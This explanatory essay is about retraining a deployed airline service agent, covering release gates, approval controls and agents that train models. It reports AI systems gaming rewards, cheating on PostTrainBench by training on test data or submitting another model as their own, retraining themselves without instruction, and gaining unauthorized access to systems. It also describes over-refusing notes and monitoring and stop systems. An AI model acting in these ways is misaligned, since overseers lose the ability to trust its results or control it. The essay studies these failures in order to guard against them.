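After the full release, returning to an earlier version takes more preparation. The airline can easily store every adapter it has ever released, since one of the size used in *TRACE* takes up about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It also needs the scaffold that the old weights worked with. Tang and colleagues' jointly trained model did worse without its own scaffold, so restoring old weights under a new scaffold may produce an agent that does worse than either the old version or the new one.

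Memory is easier to overlook. Suppose the old agent had a note to refuse every basic economy change unless a supervisor approves. That was a reasonable precaution for an agent that didn't check fares, but a retrained agent following the same note would turn away passengers who are entitled to a change. The gate should therefore test the candidate both with and without the old written skills. The reverse problem appears after a withdrawal, because notes written for the new agent may leave out steps that the old one needs written down. Bao and colleagues' smaller agent also did worse with a larger agent's skills than with its own. Two versions of the same model are more alike than those two agents, so the effect may be smaller after retraining.

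The airline should save a copy of the memory at each release and label every later note with the model version that wrote it. If the airline returns to an earlier version, it can restore that version's copy and add only the facts from later notes that are still true, such as a new baggage fee.

The training data, practice environment, verifier and settings also need to be saved, because restoring the weights doesn't remove the cause of the fault. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before this behaviour began and changed the environments before resuming training. Without that change,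 the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

A faulty agent can still affect other models after it is withdrawn, because it may have produced training examples or scored another model's attempts, and its conversations may already be in next month's dataset. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training guidelines, describes a recommendation that developers be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model. The airline can do this by recording which version produced or scored each example.

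### How many tasks a gate needs

Suppose the current model completes 80% of tasks and the candidate only 78%. At 2,000 tasks a day this means 40 more failures every day. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version needed to detect the fall is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 gives the gate a 5% chance of blocking a candidate that is in fact just as good, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The result is 6.18 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 5,100 tasks per version.

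Most gates are much smaller. With 500 tasks per version, the airline would detect the two-point fall only about one time in five. With 50, the number of airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, it could reliably detect only falls of about 22 points or more. A candidate may therefore pass a small gate only because the gate has too few tasks to reveal its losses.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps because some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both. These tasks add noise when the two samples differ, but they cancel out when the samples are the same. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter. If the candidate fails a share $b$ of the tasks that the old version passes, and passes a share $c$ that the old version fails (both as shares of all tasks), the number needed is

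$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,(b+c) - (b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

With $b$ at 6% and $c$ at 4%, the fall is still two points, but about 1,500 tasks are enough.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 20,100 | 6,200 |
| 78% | 5,100 | 1,500 |
| 75% | 860 | 240 |

A disagreement of 10% is realistic for a modest update. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents before and after the second retraining disagreed on 7.5% of the tasks. If the two versions were as different as two unrelated models, they would disagree on about 33% of tasks and the saving would disappear. An agent that chooses partly at random can also get different results on the same task from one run to the next, and averaging several attempts per task reduces this noise.

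The limited release can't use the same method, because each passenger talks to only one version. At 5% of traffic, the candidate handles 100 conversations a day. The airline would need about 28 days to detect the two-point fall, even if it could label every conversation correctly. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has only an even chance of appearing in the first week. A limited release is therefore useful mainly for finding large or frequent faults.

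An agent that passes every test for a serious failure may still fail occasionally, so the airline needs to know how high the failure rate could be. If the agent refuses all 300 test requests for another passenger's address, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. These requests are easy to generate, so the airline can test far more of them than it will ever receive from customers.

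More tests also mean more false alarms. If a gate has ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of blocking a good candidate, the gate will block a good candidate about 40% of the time. The airline can run a failed test again on new tasks before rejecting the candidate, provided it sets this rule beforehand and doesn't keep repeating the test until the candidate passes.

### What goes wrong over many rounds

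Suppose each monthly update lowers the agent's score on luggage questions by half a point. Detecting a loss that small would take about 80,000 separate tasks per version, so every candidate is likely to pass. If the airline compares each candidate only with last month's model, the agent will be ten points worse after 20 updates.

The remedy is to also compare every candidate with a fixed early version. After four rounds, the total loss is two points. A test on 1,500 shared tasks would detect a loss of that size 80% of the time if the two versions' results differ on 10% of the tasks. Results will probably differ more often between versions four updates apart. At 20%, the airline would need about 3,100 tasks, still far fewer than 80,000.

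The airline should keep the early version runnable rather than rely on its old scores, so that it can test that version on the new tasks when the fare rules or the test tasks change. For abilities that the early version never had, such as the fare check, the airline should compare later versions with the first release that had them.

Choosing between candidates can mislead the airline within a single round. One training run may save several checkpoints, and an operator may try several learning rates. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 80%, and each attempts 500 tasks. Chance alone spreads their scores, with a standard error of

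$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner looks about 3.3 points better than it is. With four candidates, the exaggeration is about 1.8 points. These figures assume the candidates' errors are independent. If all 20 attempt the same tasks and any two disagree on 10% of them, the exaggeration falls to about 1.9 points.

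This can make a worse model look better. If training has lowered the true success rate of all 20 candidates to 78%, the highest test score among them will average about 81.5%, assuming their errors are independent. The airline would then record an improvement after replacing a model that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 78% of the time.

Testing the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it removes the bias. If the result is disappointing and the airline then tests the other candidates on the same tasks, those tasks become part of the choice and no longer give an unbiased score. An operator that retrains monthly therefore needs new final tests each month, and can use the old ones to choose between later candidates. The airline has plenty of new requests to draw on, and most of the work is determining the right answer to each one.

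### Who may start a run and who may approve it

The reviewer that diagnoses a gap could technically also order the training, run the release tests and put the new weights into service. In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, that agents doing maintenance work had retrained and replaced their own models without being told to, and that such training could make private information recoverable and remove refusals. An airline should therefore split the permissions to propose a training run, start it and release its result among different people or systems. The agent's own account shouldn't be able to change the weights in service.

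OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes much stricter arrangements for its most capable models. A company should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on such a model. The ideal, according to OpenAI, is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

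*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes how approval would work. A different member of the team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims.

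The written dissent is probably the most useful part for a small operator, because one person can write it in a few hours, and that person's job is to look for what the training team missed. A veto is less useful if everyone who holds one wants the release. Mowshowitz would add the company's board and technical staff to the people who can block a run, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

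These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later described separate safety reviews before employees can use a research model and before its public release, so permission to train a model doesn't include permission to release it. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements giving four outside assessors access to checkpoints and training data. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

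Stopping a run should need less authority than starting one. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If that system fails, it blocks the models' requests until it is working again. An airline can't leave its passengers without an answer, so its service should fall back to the old version or to human staff.

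Resuming training should also require evidence. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it used the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It then resumed most of the training but kept some environments closed until someone could review them by hand. OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The airline can do something similar by trying a repaired environment in a short training run before paying for a long one.

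### Whether a person should approve every update

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Anthropic and is mixed. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. During this time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix, for faults ranging from rewards a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work. But human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

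Testing the finished model can also miss problems. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Neither finding shows how often reviewers catch bad updates, and both concern far more capable models than the airline's.

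People may do better with a short list of specific changes than with a stream of warnings. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks produces such a list. If their results differ on 10% of 1,500 tasks, the reviewer has 150 pairs of conversations to compare, which takes about a working day at three minutes each. The reviewer might notice that half the new failures involve families travelling on one booking, which a single score would not show. The airline could also follow OpenAI's rule and assume that a warning is right until someone shows otherwise.

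A two-day approval costs the airline $200 in lost benefit, at $100 a day, plus perhaps $400 in staff time. If an undetected regression were as costly as the original gap, the airline would lose $6,000 over 60 days. Approval therefore pays for itself if it stops one such regression in every ten updates. A single privacy breach could cost far more, so approval could be worthwhile even if it stopped problems less often. An airline that retrains monthly or less often should have a person approve every update.

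At a company like Cursor, whose training cycle takes about five hours, adding a day for approval to each cycle would cut releases from nearly five a day to fewer than one. People could instead approve the rewards, the tests and any change to either, and let updates that pass go into limited release automatically. They would then need to read samples regularly, because unchanged tests will keep missing the same faults. Automatic monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI says its own monitoring takes roughly 20% as much as running the models it monitors.

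Even with such a system, a person should review some updates before release. These include updates that change what the agent refuses, give it access to new tools, or follow a change to the verifier. After a verifier change, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing.

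## AI agents that carry out the retraining themselves

In *TRACE*, people wrote the training procedure and software repeated it for each gap. The airline could instead give a coding agent the model, a description of the fare problem and a graphics processor, and let the agent work out how to retrain the model.

The agent would have to carry out a known method, such as fine-tuning the model on a given set of conversations within the time allowed. It might also have to choose among methods, such as deciding whether the fare problem calls for worked examples or reinforcement learning. If the airline let the agent run the whole process of review and retraining, the agent would also have to notice gaps that nobody had named. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others, and most experiments don't test the last one because the researchers choose which gap to close.

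### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a small base model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant and a benchmark on which to improve it. There are four models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks. The agent has internet access and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test data, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

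In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short programs. It found public training data, wrote a filter to remove test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after more than five hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file, and had time for one more training run, on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours on the processor cost up to about $30.

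The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6. These are average percentages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, better prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Tool calls | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
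| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The better prompt drops the chat format and includes a few worked examples. It did about as well as ten hours of training by the best agent, except on tool calls. Base models often fail because they put the answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing this. The airline's agent can already follow instructions and format its answers, so this easy gain isn't available.

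Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had to improve only that skill, while Google needed a model that could do many things. The airline also wants to improve one skill, but it needs to keep the others, and *PostTrainBench* doesn't measure what a model loses when an agent trains it for a single benchmark.

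Newer agents have narrowed the gap. The version of *PostTrainBench* at the 2026 ICML conference reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on several of the base models, including Qwen3-4B. That model scores 4.5% without further training, and its developers' version scores 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the distance to the developers' version, whereas the best agent in March closed 36% across all four models. The comparison is rough because one model may be easier to train than the average of four.

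The two newer agents also had very different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93.5% on tool calls and 13.6% on creative writing, while Opus 4.8 reached 47.0% and 37.2%. An operator could reasonably give the same job to two agents and keep the better result, as long as it tests that result again on new tasks.

### How much the agents chose for themselves

The agents in *PostTrainBench* could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after an initial round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents put most of their effort into the data and settings, and some wrote up to ten versions of a training script. Supervised fine-tuning may be the sensible choice with ten hours and one processor. Still, the benchmark mainly tests whether agents can carry out a familiar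 method with good data, and is a weaker test of how well they choose between methods. Hebbar and colleagues had their reviewer choose among training algorithms, but didn't test whether other choices would have worked better.

An agent that trains models is a model with a scaffold, so an operator can improve either part. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several scaffolds that raised scores on *PostTrainBench*. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. RSI-Dojo instead helps improve the model's weights by producing training jobs for agents to practise on. A model can then learn to do such jobs from the records of that practice.

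### Training on the test

Some agents cheated. When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, the checking model flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 stopped training after several failed runs and submitted the developers' finished version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work.

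Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags for cheating, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags, so good results don't depend on cheating.

Other violations look more like mistakes. The public copy of the tool-call test stores its evaluation questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to identify them as test questions. It trained on them with three of the four base models. Its 89% on tool calls should come from a run without violations, since flagged runs get the untrained model's score, unless the checking model missed something. In another task, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. At about hour seven it did so, probably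 because the rule had dropped out of its context. The airline could prevent this by giving the agent an access key that works only for the evaluation.

Rank and colleagues also count a subtler case as contamination, in which Opus 4.6 looked up which tool-call questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those failure patterns. A review-and-retrain loop does much the same with a deployed model's failures. This becomes cheating when the failures come from the cases used for the final score. If the airline lets an agent train on last month's failed conversations, it should keep the release tests where the agent can't read them.

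### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents more time and a harder choice of method. The study first appeared in August 2026 under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title makes a narrower claim. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and Wen with the University of California, Berkeley. Their agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models:

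| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
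| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. They start from a survey of earlier research and can see each other's code and scores. They may change the training objective, the data and the settings, but each attempt gets only about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. The agents may not use benchmark questions, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or have a larger model write the data. Before training, each agent has to describe its method in a short paper, and two monitoring models check the code against the rules and the description.

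Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculate $c_b$, the share of the distance from the untrained score to a perfect one that the training closed. They then combine the $n$ shares with a geometric mean:

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, $S$ is 33%. If it makes no progress on the third, $S$ is zero. An agent therefore can't get a good score by fixing only one form of the problem.

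To catch side effects, the evaluator also tests general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It rejects a method if the 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the base model's. This catches severe damage but can miss smaller losses. With 500 questions and a score around 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so any smaller measured drop would pass. The check also omits skills such as using tools, which would matter most to the airline.

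The agents improved all ten behaviours. For each one, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all the automated audits, in which another model tries to provoke it over one to five turns of conversation. Training against only one benchmark didn't generalise. The airline should therefore give an agent several different tests of fare checking, such as refunds, cabin changes and family bookings, and keep one kind back for the final test.

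### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, each of whom had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent-written method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%.

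Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. At a steady pace, the agents would have made about 20 attempts in those 6.4 hours. The scoring made this disadvantage worse, because an idea that helped on three benchmarks and failed on a fourth scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero.

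The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. A fairer experiment would give people access to the same processor and scores for 48 hours, or compare people's ideas with the agents' first proposals.

The difference in cost is more convincing. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the processors, while one researcher cost up to $1,200 for a single idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

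Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results over 30 pairs of runs. All the agents had read the same published research and depended heavily on it, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Without the survey of earlier research, the share of the distance closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from one run. The agents switched methods when another scored better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can choose and adapt methods when they get frequent feedback, but weaker evidence that they can invent new ones.

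Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping random variation would raise its score. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts to fix the same failure. The cheating rate was lower than in *PostTrainBench*, possibly because the rules were stricter. The agents never saw any test questions and couldn't train until a monitor approved their code.

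Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes, so the gap in actual use may be larger than seven points.

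### A gap that nobody has named

In both experiments, the researchers told the agents what to improve and how they would measure it. In an earlier Anthropic study, researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately ambiguous prompts but still provided a score for each idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't address failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark.

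*TRACE* and the mentor from Bao and colleagues come closer, since both find gaps that nobody listed in advance. But *TRACE* needs a label for every success and failure, and the mentor needs a stronger model for comparison, so neither would easily find forbidden booking changes that nobody has reported.

Researchers could test directly whether an agent can find and fix capability gaps by planting them. They could train ten copies of an airline agent, giving nine of them a different hidden fault each and leaving one without a fault. They would then give a separate agent the fare policy and a few thousand unlabelled conversations from each copy, and ask it to find and fix whatever was wrong. An agent could do very well on *PostTrainBench* and still fail this test. The score should count the faults the agent named, the faults it fixed and any fault it reported in the fault-free copy.

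Letting the agent choose the target also makes errors harder to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even when AI agents aren't trying to sabotage research, they can produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Suppose the airline's training agent misreads the policy and concludes that basic economy passengers may never cancel. It would then report a gap wherever the model allowed a cancellation, write practice tasks that reward refusals, and test the retrained model against its own mistaken answers, so the model would pass. Someone else should therefore write the release tests from the policy, not from the training agent's description of the gap.

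### What the laboratories' figures measure

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own research AI does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction.

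IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the work in these categories was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Because a Claude model rated Claude's contribution, an independent check of a sample would make the figure more credible.

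Even if the ratings are right, the 26% figure doesn't measure how much of the work AI does without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes fully autonomous work, the level above "leads", as the AI finding a problem, deciding what to do, and building, testing and deploying a solution without people. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does this.

The figure also covers tasks one at a time, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would lead a whole retraining loop. Suppose a loop has five steps and Claude leads each one 26% of the time. It would lead all five in about 0.1% of loops (0.26⁵) if the steps were independent, or in 26% if it always led either every step or none. In both cases, a person would still supervise every step.

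The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks could increase this speedup, while the time spent checking its work could reduce it. Even a measure of speed wouldn't establish how much of the research agents do on their own, because a laboratory could double its rate of progress with people still choosing every goal, and an agent that ran the whole loop alone could be slow.

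METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the sample size, the survey's wording and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that the report left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

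OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People direct the work and set the research priorities, so this milestone again mostly measures how well AI carries out tasks that someone else has chosen.

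One of the public benchmarks in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

More detailed figures could separate the abilities. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the automation scale Anthropic uses, has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". It cautions that such a list alone wouldn't be enough to track progress towards automation. But if Anthropic published its ratings for tasks like the second, outsiders could see whether Claude's share of the work is growing in areas where people still choose the goals.

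## Whether scheduled retraining supplies the missing learning

The airline's agent improves when the loop around it finds and closes a gap, perhaps once a month. A new employee at the service desk improves mostly without anyone planning it. Researchers disagree about whether scheduled training can replace this everyday learning, and whether models need such learning at all.

### Patel's claim and the replies

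Patel argued on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025) that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs in an essay they were working on together, it picked up some of his taste and its later suggestions improved, but it lost all of this when the session ended.

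Patel compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes, where each new student reads about the mistakes of earlier students and then tries to play. No set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The comparison is less convincing for office work, because a model that reads a note about refunds can already write, calculate and use the booking system. It is also a weaker objection to retraining than to notes, because retraining changes the model itself. Patel considered a model that turns feedback into its own practice problems, but thought this "just sounds really hard". *TRACE* has since done something similar for narrow gaps in customer service, though it starts from labelled successes and failures instead of a manager's remarks.

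Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people may also learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, noticing whether an action went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He thought fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that a model could run the training itself. He did not report an experiment testing either claim.

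Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Patel in a July 2025 interview with Kantrowitz (2025). He said that ten million Nobel-level scientists who couldn't absorb new information would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He was arguing that models can have large effects without learning on the job, and Patel could still be right about what they lack. Amodei also said there was "maybe some evidence" that the problem is easier than it seems. Transformer quotes him without the "maybe". It also reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

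By Patel's standard, models still lacked continual learning in August 2026. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published that month, still discusses what will change once they have it. Partial versions were in use. Cursor retrains one model on the work of all its users, and Anthropic's "dreaming" turns past sessions into notes. Neither gives a customer a model whose weights keep updating as it learns that customer's job. Patel's own forecast in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* fits these products better. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that counted as progress, with human-level learning taking another five to ten years.

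The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel he had a hunch that such an editor was one to three years away.

### Whether reading can replace learning

In the same interview, Amodei pointed out that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei thought this supported his case, since by reading the codebase the model had learned what takes a new programmer months. Patel also doubted users' impressions, citing a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Models have improved a great deal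 since that study, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Whether reading can replace time on the job depends on how much of what an experienced worker knows is written down.

If scheduled retraining supplies most of the missing learning, an operator might never need to update the model's weights while the agent works. The agent would keep short notes in its context and fuller documents on disk, and each new model release would inherit both. General ability would come from the releases, and knowledge of the firm from the notes. Developers could also train models to write better notes. After a task, the model writes notes for fresh copies of itself, which then attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. The reward is the copies' combined score minus a penalty for the notes' length. The unrelated tasks teach the copies when to ignore a note.

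Patel objects in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that context takes up too much memory. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in context. Its weights, spread over all the tokens it trained on, come to about 0.075 bits per token, or 35 million times less. He thinks learning requires this kind of compression, which forces a learner to form general ideas. But the 320 kilobytes applies only to tokens in context. An operator can store the text itself in a few bytes per token and load the relevant parts when the agent needs them.

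Video is a harder case. Patel estimates that an hour of it takes about a million tokens, so an editor who watches a three-hour interview every week for six months takes in 78 million tokens. A context of 100 million words would be enough to hold that, and Amodei told Kantrowitz that nothing fundamental prevents one. But the largest context windows that Transformer mentions hold one to two million tokens, and Amodei concedes that models trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones.

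*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues against the opposite plan, in which a company adds successful sessions to its training data and releases a new model every month. The essay distinguishes a world model (knowledge of how things generally work) from a world state (what is going on now). It argues that monthly training improves only the world model and is therefore "only a bandaid". At the airline, training could teach the agent how rebooking works but not that a particular passenger is still waiting for Tuesday's refund. This is a good objection to retraining without memory. A loop that also keeps notes can record the pending refund, although the agent must then find the right note at the right time.

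Another view is that neither notes nor light training on new data can produce deep skill. Reading about chess doesn't make anyone a master, and models have acquired comparable skills through reinforcement learning on tasks people chose in advance. Good tasks may be scarcer than computing power. If a million tokens of output cost $10, then $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens. At 16 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for nearly a billion tasks, far more than people could write. *TRACE* and similar systems write tasks automatically, but mostly for skills the model already shows some of the time.

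These views are easier to reconcile if a system uses different methods for different kinds of learning. An agent might reason through a problem the first time, retrieve a note about it the next few times, and have the solution trained into its weights once the problem comes up every day. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly. Dividing learning this way is probably the most realistic plan, but an operator still has to decide what to keep in notes and what to train into the weights.

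### A new employee's first six months

Suppose the airline hires someone for its service desk. In her first six months, she learns which office handles children travelling alone, gets into the habit of checking the fare before changing a booking, and develops a sense of when to waive a fee for a passenger with a family emergency. She also becomes good at rebooking a planeload of people when a storm closes an airport, though nobody at the airline has written down how to do it.

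| What she learns | Notes | Scaffold | Retraining | Signal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the firm | Yes, if someone keeps them current | Yes, by looking them up | Possible, but slow to correct | The right answer from a document or colleague |
| Habits | Sometimes | Yes, if a program can check the step | Yes | A check of how the agent worked, as well as the result |
| Tacit judgement | Partly, through past cases | Only by passing hard cases to staff | Probably, with enough cases | Experienced staff's decisions on the same cases |
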